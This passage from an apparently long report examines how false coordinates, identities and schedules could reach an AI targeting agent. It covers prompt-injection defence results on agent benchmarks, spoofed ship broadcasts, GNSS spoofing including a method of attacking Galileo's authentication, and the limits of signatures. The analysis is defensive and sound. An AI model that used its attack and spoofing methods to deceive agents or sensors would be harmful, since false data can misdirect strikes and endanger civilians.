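This defence of labels holds only if some consequential actions rely on trusted data alone. The maritime agent has no such actions, so labels would not reduce the number of approvals its operators must give. If an officer already reviews every strike, requiring approval at line 5 adds little delay, but requiring it at line 4 would delay every drone flight.

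*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that compares the effects of each tool call with what the user's request authorised. On AgentDojo, the most damaging group of attacks succeeded between 48% and 100% of the time against undefended agents, depending on the model. PACE cut this to between 0% and 8%, while the share of tasks completed fell by less than three percentage points.

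That result suggests that much of CaMeL's performance penalty is avoidable in office work. But on a smaller set of matched cases from another benchmark, AgentDyn, PACE reduced completed tasks from 66.7% to 33.3%. In a separate test, an attacker could adapt to the defence over repeated attempts. The attacker succeeded against the undefended agent in 21 of 30 cases and against PACE in none. In all 30, however, the attacker wanted something the user had not authorised, so the test does not cover a false position inside the commander's watch area, which would fall within the commander's authorisation.

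*APPA* (2026) also suggests that some of the losses from blocking are avoidable. Its system, which helps an agent recover after a refusal, completed 69.2% to 76.7% of runs without a successful attack, compared with 35.8% to 45.0% for a version of FIDES. Those figures come from prompts that encouraged the agent to obey embedded instructions. Under ordinary prompts, APPA trailed FIDES with one of the three models. The agent can recover this way only if it has another permitted way to finish the task.

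How much lost work is worth accepting depends on the harm that a wrong action does. The FactAuthBench results for Qwen allow a rough calculation. Let *W* be the harm of one wrong action, measured in completed tasks, and suppose that attackers interfere with one task in ten. CaMeL is then the better choice over AuthorityFlow if

0.1 × 0.0834 × *W* > 0.9 × 0.3889 − 0.1 × 0.0209.

The left side is the harm from the extra attacks that CaMeL stops. The right side is the work lost on clean tasks, minus the small gain in tasks completed under attack. The inequality holds when *W* is above about 42. If attackers interfere with half of all tasks, the threshold drops to about four. A strike on a ferry would plausibly exceed either figure, while a wasted drone flight might not, so the two calls could justify different levels of strictness.

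### What carries over to targeting

The calculation assumes that a targeting agent would show the same rates, but there is good reason to doubt this. In FactAuthBench, the attacker cannot alter the protected records, so the correct account number is usually still available. The agent's mistake is to take the value from the wrong source, which a defence can recognise and purification can often correct.

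Other civilian tests also leave the agent a way to find the correct answer. In *When Tools Silently Lie* (2026), the researchers let each tool run normally and then replaced its result with a plausible false one. They left the source data unchanged, so an agent could still use it to work out the right answer. In *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026), the agent caught a misspelled software address by checking it against the hosting site's records.

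No comparable record exists for the minelayer, but AuthorityFlow's method could still help to some extent. Suppose engineers gave the maritime agent this invented table, in which 1 means that a source may settle a fact:

| Source | Position | Identity | Time window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coastal radar | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Ship's own radio broadcast | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Intercepted message | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The crew's false broadcast of a position 30 kilometres to the east would now fail, because the agent is not allowed to use a broadcast to determine a position. If the radar had also detected the ship, the agent could use the radar's position instead. This improves on giving all three sources a single "untrusted" label.

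However, a false radar echo would pass, because the evidence supports the position and the table allows radar to be used to confirm it. A time window calculated from that echo would pass for the same reason. A false name in the broadcast would also pass, because radar cannot read a ship's name and the engineers had to let some source supply it. If they set every entry in the table to 0, the agent could never nominate anything.

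The 93.06% figure measures how often a model used the attacker's value in office tasks where a better source was usually available, so it does not estimate how often a military agent would be deceived. If a forged report is the only report of a ship, even an agent that works perfectly may pass it on every time. If several sensors disagree, the rate depends on how the agent weighs them, which the office tasks do not test.

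The figures for tasks lost to blocking are more likely to understate the problem. SPA lost almost half its completed tasks because some legitimate actions needed low-integrity data, whereas every nomination of a moving target needs such data.

The civilian results apply best where trusted records exist, as they do for a surveyed bridge. If an intercepted message gave different coordinates for the bridge, AuthorityFlow's source test could reject them just as it rejects an attacker's bank account.

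Freezing the table may also conflict with one reason to use a military agent. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) argues that agents built on language models are well suited to combining battlefield data, partly because they can switch sensors when one degrades and remember which to trust in which conditions. But an agent that changes its table in response to sensor data loses the protection of the freeze. An enemy could then jam the radar to push the agent towards broadcasts, which are easier to fake.

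### Public tests of military agents

No public test of a military agent appears to measure how often a false coordinate, identity or time reaches a strike or tasking call, though existing tests measure related things.

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945. One part of the test replaced between 20% and 80% of the tactical data with conflicting reports from apparently credible sources. This resembles deception, except that the test applied the changes at random, whereas an enemy would choose the most damaging ones. Three AI judges then scored the models' written recommendations. The models made no tool calls, so the scores do not show which false values would have reached a tool call's arguments.

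*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) measures how many of the targets that models choose in a simulated conflict are civilian or have both civilian and military uses. It does not compare the choices with a correct answer.

Research on civilian drones comes closer in one respect, because the attacks reach the agent through its observations. *α³-SecBench* (Ferrag, Lakas and Debbah, 2026) tested 23 language models on simulated drone missions with attacks on sensing, navigation and other functions. Many models detected that something was wrong but did not respond safely. The overall score combines detecting an attack, identifying the weakness behind it, falling back to safe behaviour and using tools properly, and it ranged from 12.9% to 57.1%. It would not separate out any case in which a model flagged an attack but still sent the drone to a false position.

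*Defense-in-Depth at the Perception-Reasoning Interface of LLM-Centric Agentic UAV Swarms* (2026) finds the same gap in defense research, with little work on protecting the structured data, such as sensor states and communication links, that software passes to a language model for scheduling drones.

The closest parallel to an enemy who controls the evidence comes from computer security. *ATOBench* (2026) tests agents that probe a computer system for weaknesses while the system returns deceptive responses. The agent uses each response both to choose its next probe and as evidence for its final report, much as a radar track can direct the drone in line 4 and then support the nomination in line 5.

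## How coordinates, identities and schedules come under enemy influence

Shipping records and past wars can show how a false position or a borrowed name gets into military data, which simulated office work cannot. In *The Data Is the Target*, Bresnick and Probasco (2026) argue that the growing use of AI to analyse large amounts of data makes corrupting that data a possible military strategy. They list the US, Russia, China and Israel among the countries adopting AI decision-support systems. Most documented deceptions have targeted navigation receivers, shipping analysts and radio operators rather than AI agents, but an agent that reads the same data would receive the same false values even if nobody intended to deceive it.

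### Three points of entry

A ship's position reaches an agent in steps. The ship gives off light, radio waves or a radar echo. A sensor measures them, and a data link carries the measurement. Software, sometimes a language model, then extracts a value. If *x* is the scene with everything it emits, *m* the measurement and *e* the extraction, the value is

*v* = *e*(*m*(*x*)).

An enemy can make *v* wrong by interfering with *x*, *m* or *e*.

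Coordinates, identities and schedules all come under enemy influence in the Automatic Identification System (AIS), which ships use to broadcast their identity, position, speed, course and voyage details by radio. The International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, requires AIS on all passenger ships and on other ships above 300 gross tons. A ship's reported position normally comes from its own GPS receiver.

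A ship's crew can falsify its location at the source by making its Automatic Identification System (AIS) transponder broadcast a position that the GPS receiver never computed. *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore* (Raymaker, Von Brock et al., 2026) calls this *self-spoofing*. Its example is the *Hyperion*, a tanker under sanctions for carrying Russian oil, which reported positions on dry land near Vladivostok during voyages to China. Other ships on the route at the time showed nothing similar. The false positions worked on distant observers who relied on satellite AIS data, as a targeting agent often does, but would not have fooled anyone in the harbour who could see the ship. Switching AIS off would also have hidden the ship, but insurers and ports treat a missing signal as a warning sign.

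Disguises and decoys also belong to this group, because they change what there is to observe.

An enemy can also deceive a ship's GPS receiver without tampering with the ship. Civilian GPS signals usually carry no proof of origin, so a nearby transmitter can override them with a stronger counterfeit. The receiver then computes a false position, which the ship's transponder broadcasts. Scientific American's *Why ships in the Strait of Hormuz can’t trust their navigation screens* describes stationary ships that appeared to trace large circles as a result. Crews in the strait have periodically had to steer by eye since at least June 2025.

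**The software or model** can turn an accurate measurement into a wrong value. If two ships use the same radio identity number, a tracking program may treat them as one ship and draw a track that jumps back and forth between them. This category also includes a hostile sentence that misleads the maritime agent's quarantined model.

Several of these can affect the same ship. SkyTruth's *Analysis Shows Intercepted Oil Tanker Demonstrated Spoofing Activity* (2026) examined a tanker's AIS record for 2025. On 5 July, outside interference made the ship appear to circle an Iranian oil terminal for 33 minutes. Its positions were false again between 5 and 9 July, this time very probably because somebody on board had manipulated the broadcast. Likely falsification also occurred off the north coast of South America from 27 October to 8 December.

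It matters where false data enters, because a protection for one step does little for the others. Signal authentication, which lets a receiver confirm where a signal came from, could defeat counterfeit satellite signals but not a crew that lies about its position. An agent that receives only the final coordinates cannot tell which of the two happened. It needs more data, which the largest study of false ship positions got by comparing each ship with its neighbours.

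### How common false ship positions are

Raymaker and colleagues analysed AIS data from more than 367,000 ships, covering late November 2024 to early February 2025. They looked mainly for interference that affects many ships at once, in three stages:

1. For each ship, the software predicts the next position from the last one, assuming a steady speed and heading: x̂(*t* + Δ*t*) = x(*t*) + v(*t*) · Δ*t*. It flags a reported position that lies more than 5 km from the prediction, implies a speed above 60 knots, or falls on land.
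2. It records an episode only if it has flagged at least 70% of the ship's positions in a 30-minute window.
3. It searches for episodes that coincide in place and time. If many ships jump together, the cause is probably outside them. If one ship jumps alone, the software puts it down to self-spoofing or a faulty transmitter.

The software found 17,936 episodes on 2,663 ships. Half lasted 40 minutes or less. The episodes clustered in 31 persistent zones, which the researchers graded by the strength of the evidence. Thirteen zones matched outside evidence of spoofing, such as incident reports. Nine more had patterns too regular for real navigation but no outside confirmation, and the evidence for the other nine was only suggestive.

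The researchers gave two counts for each area. The strict count uses the 70% rule, and the loose count includes any ship with at least one flagged position. The figures for the last three areas are peaks.

| Area | Ships, strict count | Ships, loose count | What the reports showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black Sea | 902 | 2,297 | Circles, and jumps of up to hundreds of kilometres |
| Israel and the Red Sea | 58 | 1,002 | Ships at an airport in Jordan; straight false tracks near Port Sudan |
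| Canary Islands | 7 | 403 | Repeated episodes |
| Gulf of Mexico | 13 | 1,196 | Simultaneous jumps on one day |
| Panama Canal | 9 | 559 | Jumps on one day |

The two counts differ widely, especially outside the war zones, so neither is reliable as the number of deceived ships. The evidence that the zones exist is stronger. The researchers varied the 5 km limit between 2 and 10 km and found all 31 zones every time. They also tested the method on 22 of the world's busiest ports, where nobody had reported spoofing, and in the median port it flagged fewer than one ship in a thousand. The typical zone contained ships from 30 flag states, so their crews are unlikely to have coordinated false reports.

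Some of the interference followed the same pattern months apart. In January 2025, ships near Port Sudan jumped onto straight false tracks. In May, the container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground in the Red Sea after its reported position jumped onto a line at the same latitude as the January tracks, matching to five decimal places of a degree, or about a metre. It was stuck for more than five weeks. Someone who had mapped the zone in January could have warned the ship that its GPS was unreliable there.

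The 2,663 ships are about 0.7% of all the ships in the study. That share understates the risk to a navy, because the interference is concentrated around the conflicts where a navy would use a targeting agent. It is also a minimum, because the method misses shifts of under 5 km and episodes of under 30 minutes, and excludes any ship that moves alone. A false position that was this small and brief, and affected only one ship, could still misdirect a strike.

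The study counts self-spoofing by ships under sanctions separately, and puts it at between 16 and 215 ships. The wide range suggests how hard it is to distinguish deliberate spoofing from a faulty transmitter when only one ship is involved.

### Coordinates

Measurements of a position never agree exactly, even without tampering, so any check on a coordinate has to allow a margin of error, and a false value inside the margin passes. Raymaker and colleagues set their margin at 5 km because timing errors and reflected signals can shift a position by hundreds of metres, and a tighter limit would have raised more false alarms. A circle of that radius covers about 79 square kilometres, less than 1% of the 100-by-100-kilometre watch area, but it still lets the enemy choose among some 785,000 squares ten metres across. Choosing one of those squares takes almost 20 bits, compared with 27 for a square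 anywhere in the watch area.

Engineers would allow a much smaller margin of error for a weapon than for a map of interference. The effect of the remaining error depends on what is nearby. In open water, a shift of 200 metres probably leaves the intended ship as the nearest one, but in a harbour it could move the coordinates to the next berth. Navigators have the same difficulty, as Georgia Tech (2026) points out: the margin for error disappears near the shore, where depths change quickly and large ships are slow to turn.

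A check that compares each new position with a prediction from the last few can also miss slow drift, because it limits the size of each jump but not how far a false track can move over several hours. If the track never moves faster than a real ship, the check won't flag it. Radionavigation Lab's *RNL GPS Spoofing Retrospective* (2026) describes a demonstration of such drift, in which researchers from the University of Texas subtly moved a superyacht, the *White Rose of Drachs*, a mile off course.

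#### Ukrainian drones over NATO territory

False coordinates had much worse effects in the Baltic region in 2026. *How Russia is turning Ukraine's drones against NATO* (Livingstone, 2026) reports Lithuania's account that transmitters in Kaliningrad, a Russian territory on the Baltic, send counterfeit satellite signals that override a drone's navigation and push it off course. Lithuania counted 36 such transmitters in May 2026, up from three at the start of 2025, with a reach of 450 km. On 7 May, a stray drone exploded at an oil depot in Latvia. On 19 May, a Romanian F-16 on NATO patrol shot down another over Estonia. A drone alert the next day sent people in Vilnius to shelters and closed the city's airport.

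The counterfeit signals were a deliberate deception. It is less clear whether Russia wanted the drones to reach NATO territory, as Lithuania says it did. The interference increases whenever Ukrainian drones fly towards Russian targets, which would also happen if its main purpose were to protect those targets.

The destination stored in such a drone can be perfectly correct. Let *g* be the destination, *p* the drone's true position and δ the error that the false signal adds. In the simplest case, the drone relies on satellite navigation alone and the error stays constant. The drone then flies until its *reported* position matches the destination:

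*p* + δ = *g*, so *p* = *g* − δ.

If the error is 80 km to the east, the drone arrives 80 km west of its destination.

This adds a problem for line 4 of the maritime plan, which sends the drone. The drone could go to the wrong place even if a commander had supplied the coordinates and every label was "trusted". Suppose it then sees a ship at a distance *r* from itself. Its software adds *r* to the reported position and places the ship at *g* + *r*, close to where the agent expected one. The ship is really at *g* + *r* − δ. The nomination in line 5 would then include a clear photograph of a real ship in a different place, which would seem to confirm the false track.

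#### The Kandahar air strike

On 5 December 2001, an American air controller north of Kandahar used a handheld GPS unit to work out the coordinates of a Taliban position. The battery ran out before the strike, and the controller replaced it. The Washington Post reported in March 2002 that the unit displayed its own position when it restarted. The controller passed those coordinates to a B-52 bomber. Its 2,000-pound satellite-guided bomb landed on a command post that American soldiers shared with their Afghan allies, killing three Americans and several Afghans.

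In this accident, the unit displayed its own position accurately and the bomb went to the coordinates it was given, but those coordinates were the unit's position rather than the target's. A latitude and longitude do not show whose position they give, so a tool that receives only those two numbers cannot distinguish the target from the person who requested the strike.

Since no enemy had influenced the coordinates, an information-flow system could reasonably have labeled them trusted. Old or mistaken records can cause similar harm, as in the 1999 bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade and, reportedly, the 2026 strike on a school in Minab.

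### Identities

A coordinate describes where an object is, while a track number or a ship's name refers to the object. The number or name can stop referring to that object even when every measurement of the object is accurate.

An identity also has no margin of error. In the earlier example, the minelayer is track 4417 and the dredger is track 4420. The numbers are close, but an agent that confuses them has picked a different ship. Some identities contain a partial safeguard. For example, a ship's International Maritime Organization number ends in a digit calculated from the others, so software can detect many typing errors, but it cannot detect a valid number that belongs to another ship.

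#### USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The crew had mistaken the airliner for an attacking Iranian fighter.

The cruiser's combat system had first given the aircraft the track number 4474, while another American ship, the *Sides*, was tracking it as 4131. When the data network matched the two tracks, it kept 4131 for both. The number 4474 then went to a military aircraft far away. According to later reconstructions, the captain asked what 4474 was doing and heard that it was descending, as an attacker might. The distant aircraft was descending, but the airliner was climbing.

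The number was probably only part of the cause. The US Navy's investigation found that the cruiser's recorded data showed the airliner climbing steadily, and attributed the crew's contrary reports largely to stress and the expectation of an attack. It also found that the crew had wrongly linked the airliner to a military identification code, probably because an operator's equipment was still picking up replies from the airport the flight had left, where there was a military aircraft.

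Iran had not planted the number or the code, so the identity error was an accident. It shows that the software can lose an identity without any false measurement, and that a person in charge of the decision may not notice. The radar had the right altitude for both aircraft, but the question was about one aircraft and the answer was about the other.

A targeting agent could make the same mistake between two lines of its plan. The maritime agent picks a track number in line 3 but does not nominate it until line 5, after the drone flight. If the tracking system merged two tracks in the meantime and reused the number, the nomination would contain the coordinates of one ship and the number of another. Software that checked the number and coordinates against the current list of tracks might catch this. It would not catch a swap before line 3, because the number and coordinates would then agree.

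#### Borrowed and exchanged names

Russia's "shadow fleet" of tankers, which carries oil in defiance of sanctions, deliberately hides which ship is which. FleetLeaks' *Putin's Shadow Fleet Maneuvers Emerge in British Isles Water* (2026) describes a manoeuvre called a "handshake", in which a tanker drifts towards a fishing vessel, the two briefly cross paths, and they sail away with each other's identity. Tracking screens then show the tanker as a fishing vessel and the fishing vessel as a tanker, although neither ship has physically changed.

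The exchange is hardest for software to detect where the ships cross, because they are at almost the same position there and position alone does not show which later report continues which earlier track. The broadcast identities would normally show this, but the crews have exchanged them. An agent ordered to find the tanker could then send a drone after the fishing vessel or nominate it as a target.

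Other tankers take the identity of a ship that is no longer in service. In January 2026, a tanker in the English Channel was broadcasting the number of a ship that had been scrapped or had left the register. A researcher quoted in RUSI's *‘Zombie’ oil tanker sails in Channel as fears of Russian retaliation grow* (2026) called this a "dead vessel identity". Lloyd's List Intelligence's *The Secret Lives of the Shadow Fleet* adds that some tankers use invented numbers, or the numbers of ships under construction or working tankers. Checking against a register of valid numbers would expose an invented number but not one taken from a working tanker.

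All of these tankers would pass the invented source table for AuthorityFlow, which lets a ship's own broadcast settle its identity.

#### The Pirop

A ship can also report two positions at once under its own name. On 27 August 2026, the Russian-flagged tanker *Pirop* reported one position near the Bosporus and another about 800 km away, off a different part of the Turkish coast. FleetLeaks' *Russia's Shadow Fleet Fakes Ship Locations to Evade Drones* (2026) relays the details from an October report in the Financial Times. Turkey requires ships to transmit their position when they pass through the strait, so some tankers switched on a true broadcast for the passage while a separate false one continued.

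Tankers other than the *Pirop* also sent false positions. At least 12 tankers under sanctions used identical devices to do so, and six of them reported two positions at once, according to the Ukrainian site h.ua's *12 танкерів «тіньового флоту» РФ у Чорному морі синхронно підробляли AIS-координати* (2026). The site credits the findings to Lloyd's List Intelligence and University College London.

A faulty transponder might explain the false position of one of these ships, but hardly all of them. Ollie Ballinger, a researcher who tracks the shadow fleet, noticed that the positions never changed, even though waves and currents move an anchored ship slightly. Several tankers' positions had also frozen at the same minute, 8:13 a.m. UTC, which Ballinger took as a sign of possible coordination.

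When two reports place a ship of the same name 800 km apart, detecting the problem is easier than deciding what to do with the reports. Software that treats them as one ship will draw an impossible track. If it averages the positions, it will put the ship about 400 km from either of them. If it splits the reports into two tracks, one track will have no ship, and an agent may send a drone there or propose a strike. Rejecting both reports would discard the true one, which helps a crew that wants to hide.

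The analysts had two clues to which position was false, the frozen coordinates and the Turkish rule. Both came from outside the two AIS messages, which were well formed and gave possible positions for a ship. The frozen coordinates also depended on a flaw in the forgery, so that clue may not be available next time.

The tankers have both commercial and military reasons to hide. In September, Ukraine's government said that it had attacked more than 300 Russian vessels in 11 weeks. A research director at Lloyd's List Intelligence linked the new behaviour to those attacks and to pressure from the European Union. If that is right, the *Pirop* is among the closest public examples of a false value meant to mislead someone choosing targets, although nothing in the reports indicates that the value misled an AI agent.

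### Schedules

The time windows an agent receives usually describe events that have not happened yet. A radar can measure where a ship is, and a camera can sometimes confirm which ship it is, but neither can observe where the ship will be at noon tomorrow. The agent has to rely on what someone has said or on a forecast from the ship's earlier movements, and the enemy may control both. AIS messages, for example, include a destination and an expected arrival time that the crew enter by hand.

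The best-known deception of this kind took place before the Battle of Midway. In May 1942, American codebreakers in Hawaii learned that Japan planned to attack a place it called "AF". They believed this was Midway, a small American base in the Pacific, but others in the Navy doubted it. The codebreakers arranged for Midway to send a false radio report, in plain English, that its fresh-water plant had broken down. Japanese listeners intercepted the message and believed it, and the Americans soon decrypted a Japanese report that AF was short of water.

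The message was about a plant, but it also contained a schedule, since the garrison would either receive water or run out within two weeks. An agent that processed such an intercept correctly could have put a two-week window into a tool call, perhaps to send aircraft to look for the supply ship.

Probably no check would have exposed the lie in time. The message did come from Midway, so proof of its origin would have made it more convincing. It described an ordinary mishap, and Japan had nobody on the island who could inspect the plant. Waiting two weeks might have revealed that the garrison still had water, but by then the battle would have begun.

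The Americans only needed the Japanese to repeat the news of the shortage under the name "AF", which would confirm what the name meant. A tasking agent could similarly give away information. Suppose an intercepted message mentions a meeting between two boats at 14:00, and a drone appears overhead then. Whoever wrote the message now knows that someone is reading that channel and acting on it. In the maritime plan, this would happen in line 4, before any officer had seen a nomination.

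A wrong clock can also disrupt a schedule. GPS supplies time as well as position, and a counterfeit signal can falsify either. If one sensor's clock is ten minutes slow, a track that combines its reports with those of other sensors may be wrong by just over 6 km for a ship moving at 20 knots, even though each sensor measured the ship's position correctly. A clock error is easier to find than a false plan because engineers can immediately compare the clock with another one.

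An intercepted schedule can be authentic and sincere and still turn out to be wrong, because the enemy can change the plan. A minelayer's captain might tell the crew by radio that they will sail at noon, then later decide to wait until three. An agent that checked the message in the morning would have found nothing wrong, but a drone sent to meet the ship at noon would arrive three hours early. The captain might have changed the plan because of the weather, or because someone on board had seen the drone.

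## What authentication and provenance can prove

The minelayer captain's message about sailing at noon was genuine, and proof of that would not have stopped the drone from arriving three hours early. *Authentication*, which means checking that a message really came from its apparent sender, is still the usual engineering answer to false broadcasts. How much it helps depends on which of four claims an agent needs to rely on:

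- This sender produced the message.
- Nobody has altered it since.
- It describes the moment it appears to describe.
- It is true.

A digital signature is evidence of who sent a message and whether it was altered. The sender's software computes the signature from the message and a secret key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. If someone changes one digit of a latitude in transit, the check fails. A successful check shows only that somebody who held the secret key signed exactly this message, so an enemy who captures a radar along with its key can sign false reports.

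A signature alone does not show that a message is new, so an enemy can record a signed report and send it again a week later. Ross Anderson's textbook chapter *Protocols* describes the usual remedy, which is to include a timestamp or a *nonce*, a number used only once. The receiver has to check for more than an immediate repeat. An early prepayment electricity meter in South Africa tested only whether each code differed from the last one, so a customer could buy two cheap codes and alternate them indefinitely.

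A signed timestamp records what the signer's clock showed, so a sensor with a drifting clock would go on producing valid signatures over wrong times. In a Norwegian test in 2024, engineers gradually strengthened a counterfeit satellite signal over about 40 minutes. According to TechSpot's *Norway spent 40 minutes convincing a helicopter's GPS it was flying* (2026), the false position was easy to see on a map, but to measure the effect on time, the engineers needed a reference clock connected by fibre-optic cable to a receiver outside the test area.

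A provenance record lists where a value came from and what each program did to it. If every program signs its entry, an investigator can confirm that the navy's own radar measured an echo and that the tracking software then averaged it with two others. The signatures would still be valid if the echo came from a decoy.

Whether a message is true depends on the sender as well. Let A mean that a report is authentic and T that it is true. Then

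P(T) = P(A) · P(T | A) + P(not A) · P(T | not A).

Good authentication brings P(A), the probability that a report is genuine, close to 1. Cryptography cannot raise P(T | A), the probability that a genuine report from this sender is true. That probability may be high for a navy's own radar and low for a tanker hiding from sanctions.

### Galileo's signed navigation messages

Galileo, the European Union's satellite navigation system, has authenticated its public navigation messages since July 2025 through a service called OSNMA. Each satellite broadcasts data about its orbit and clock, plus a repeating code that a receiver uses to time the signal's journey. OSNMA protects the data with a short tag computed from a secret key. In the usual mode, the data go out in one 30-second block, the tag in the next and the key in the one after that. By the time a forger could use the key, it is out of date.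 Each key is also a hash (a one-way scrambling) of the key that follows it:

K*ᵢ* = Hash(K*ᵢ*₊₁).

A receiver can trace a new key back to a signed starting key, but nobody can work out the next key from the old ones. The European Union's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) Service Definition Document (SDD)* (2025) requires at least 40 tag bits, so a random guess would succeed about once in a trillion attempts.

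This stops an attacker from inventing satellite orbits. It does not stop an attacker from changing when the signals arrive. For each satellite *j*, the receiver solves

ρ*ⱼ* = ‖**x** − **x***ⱼ*‖ + *c* · *b*,

where **x** is its own position, **x***ⱼ* the satellite's position, *c* the speed of light and *b* the error in its own clock. The satellite's position comes from the authenticated data. The measured distance ρ*ⱼ* comes from the arrival time, which OSNMA does not authenticate. A change of one microsecond in the arrival of one signal changes that distance by 300 metres. As Wang, Zhang and colleagues note in *GalSAS-SDR-SIM* (2026), an attacker can manipulate the timing while keeping the navigation data valid. In terms of integrity labels, trusted satellite positions and untrusted distances give an untrusted position.

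The defence against old messages has a weakness too. Once the satellites have released a key, anyone can use it to make valid tags for the past, so a receiver must reject messages whose Galileo time differs from its own clock by more than a set limit, typically 30 seconds. *Practical Spoofing Attacks against Galileo OSNMA with Time-Synchronization Manipulation* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that this test doesn't check either time against the true time. When the researchers shifted both together, all four receivers they tested, including two commercial ones, reported false positions as authenticated. The attack works only if the receiver takes its time from a source that the attacker can tamper with, so a well-protected clock would prevent it.

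The European Union's definition document for OSNMA restricts the service to uses that do not affect human safety and does not guarantee the position a receiver computes. The service also authenticates messages from satellites whose signal status is "Unhealthy", so a receiver has to check a satellite's status as well as its authentication tag.

OSNMA has nonetheless spread quickly. All newly registered trucks and buses in the EU have needed it in their tachographs since December 2025, and Romania requires Galileo-authenticated positioning in new patrol vessels, according to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026). Another service, still in development in August 2026, will authenticate the timing code, but only some time after the signal arrives. The European Union considers all these public services insufficient for government needs and offers governments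 a separate encrypted signal.

None of this restores a signal an enemy has drowned out with noise. Harding (2026), in *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming*, reports that jamming near the Strait of Hormuz targets navigation systems on up to 1,000 ships a day. In the maritime plan, a better-protected signal would mainly help the drone in line 4 determine its position.

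### Mode 5 and the meaning of silence

Military forces use *identification friend or foe* (IFF) to authenticate identity. One aircraft or ship sends a radio challenge, and a transponder on the other replies. Mode 5, the current US and NATO version, encrypts both the challenge and the reply. In the textbook form shown in University of Cambridge lecture slides (2023), the challenge is a fresh number N and the correct reply is {N}ₖ, which is N encrypted with a key that only friendly forces hold.

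An enemy cannot reuse a recorded reply, because each challenge is different. The slides also show that the textbook form can fail if an enemy aircraft passes the challenge to a second friendly aircraft and returns that aircraft's answer, which is genuine and fresh but comes from the wrong aircraft. Mode 5 adds a check on the time of day and a number for each platform, according to *On the Security of the Automatic Dependent Surveillance-Broadcast Protocol* (2013). Mode 5's cryptographic details are classified, so outsiders cannot judge how well it resists such relaying.

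A missing reply is harder to interpret than a valid one. DOT&E's *Mark XIIA Mode 5 IFF*, a 2014 report from the Pentagon's weapons-testing office, describes a system that uses transponders to identify friendly platforms and needs other techniques to identify neutrals and enemies. A ferry, a minelayer and a friendly jet with a broken transponder would all fail to reply. An enemy can therefore do harm by jamming replies, without forging any. *Cryptographic Authentication of Navigation Protocols* warned that jamming an older IFF system could lead to friendly fire, because forces sometimes treat silence as a sign of a hostile aircraft. Mode 5's signal is harder to jam, but its encryption doesn't help when a reply is blocked.

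In December 2024, the US cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea and narrowly missed another. The crew had tagged both jets as "unknown". Investigators partly blamed an "expectation and false belief" that the IFF and data-link systems were working, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). But some displays showed no Mode 5 information and others showed old IFF data (Defense-Aerospace, *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*, 2025). The U.S. Navy's summary emphasizes poor joint training, weak backup among the crew and a lack of cohesion in the strike group.

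A targeting agent that received only the word "unknown" would be worse off than the crew, who could have asked about the equipment. Its data should distinguish between a target that did not reply, a target that nobody challenged, and a fault in the interrogator. Mode 5 can also broadcast a position taken from GPS, so an authenticated friendly aircraft may report a false position with no intent to deceive.

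The US Air Force is still upgrading its fleet to Mode 5 while it develops a successor, Mark XIIB, according to HigherGov's *Combat Identification*, a summary of budget papers. The maritime agent could use Mode 5 to remove friendly ships from its list of candidates, but not to distinguish the minelayer from the dredger.

### Signed sensors and the decoy

Signing a sensor's output protects it in transit to the agent. *Watch This Space* (2023), a study of satellite security, considers properly implemented cryptography a solution to forged satellite downlinks, but notes that some older systems lack it. Drones have less computing power and bandwidth to spare. *UAV Traffic Management* (2022) judges standard website encryption too demanding for them and discusses lightweight alternatives.

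Such a signature stops an enemy from replacing the drone's picture with an edited one. But suppose the enemy anchors a convincing mock-up of a minelayer. The drone photographs it and signs the image, the time and its own position. All the signed information is correct, because the camera did record that image at that time and place. However, the agent needs to know whether the object is a minelayer. The camera didn't measure that, so a person or a model has to infer it from the picture.

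When data is labeled "trusted", it is easy to forget that authenticated data can be wrong. In 1987, an Iraqi jet attacked the US frigate *Stark* in the Persian Gulf and killed 37 sailors. An American surveillance aircraft had designated the jet as "friendly", according to Norsk Luftvern's *Blue-on-Blue Air Defence Coordination Challenges* (2026). A valid signature would have confirmed that the designation came from an American aircraft, but the designation would still have been wrong, and the signature might have made the *Stark*'s crew less likely to question it.

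An engineer who marks a radar as trusted may mean only that its cables and software are secure. Another engineer who writes the rule for `nominate` may take the mark to mean that the radar's coordinates are fit for a strike. The agent then accepts a decoy's position without warning, because the radar's data no longer carries the label that would have prompted a check.

### Ship broadcasts without signatures

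AIS has no authentication. Around 21 November 2026, ship-tracking sites showed an Iranian supertanker called *Khat Shekan* in the Strait of Hormuz. Its signal indicated that it had sailed past the US blockade, as gCaptain's *Fake Iran Tanker Highlights Uncertainty Around Hormuz Traffic* (2026) reports. The monitoring service TankerTrackers said the tanker did not exist, and satellite images showed no ship making the journey, according to FleetLeaks' *Spoofed AIS Tanker Signal Poses as Iranian Ship at Hormuz* (2026).

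A day after the signal appeared, President Trump said that any Iranian ship trying to breach the blockade would end up "at the bottom of the sea". The phantom tanker matched that description. An agent with those criteria and only AIS data could have nominated it as a target, which would have endangered any real ship near the reported position.

Signed broadcasts would stop an outsider from inventing a ship if the authority issuing the keys was honest. National ship registries are the natural issuers. UKMTO's *Voluntary Reporting Area Overview* (2026), a British naval report on traffic through the strait, lists five ships under flags marked "False". Signing would reveal that those ships had no valid key. But a government that wanted a phantom tanker could have its registry issue a valid key to a ship that did not exist.

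A signature also would not stop a crew with a valid key from lying, as the *Pirop*'s crew apparently did, or catch an honest crew's mistake. On 29 January 2026, at least seven ships near Los Angeles broadcast positions that jumped around, and one container ship's reported speed passed 100 knots. Haley and Goward (2026), in *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping*, consider an announced American GPS test the most likely cause. If AIS messages were signed, the impossible speed would still have carried a valid signature from the right ship.

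### A separate history for each field

The values in such a message have quite different origins. The table below assumes that ships sign their broadcasts and that the navy's receiver adds the time each broadcast arrives.

| Field | Where the value comes from | Who could make it false |
|---|---|---|
| Identity number | A setting in the transponder | The owner or crew |
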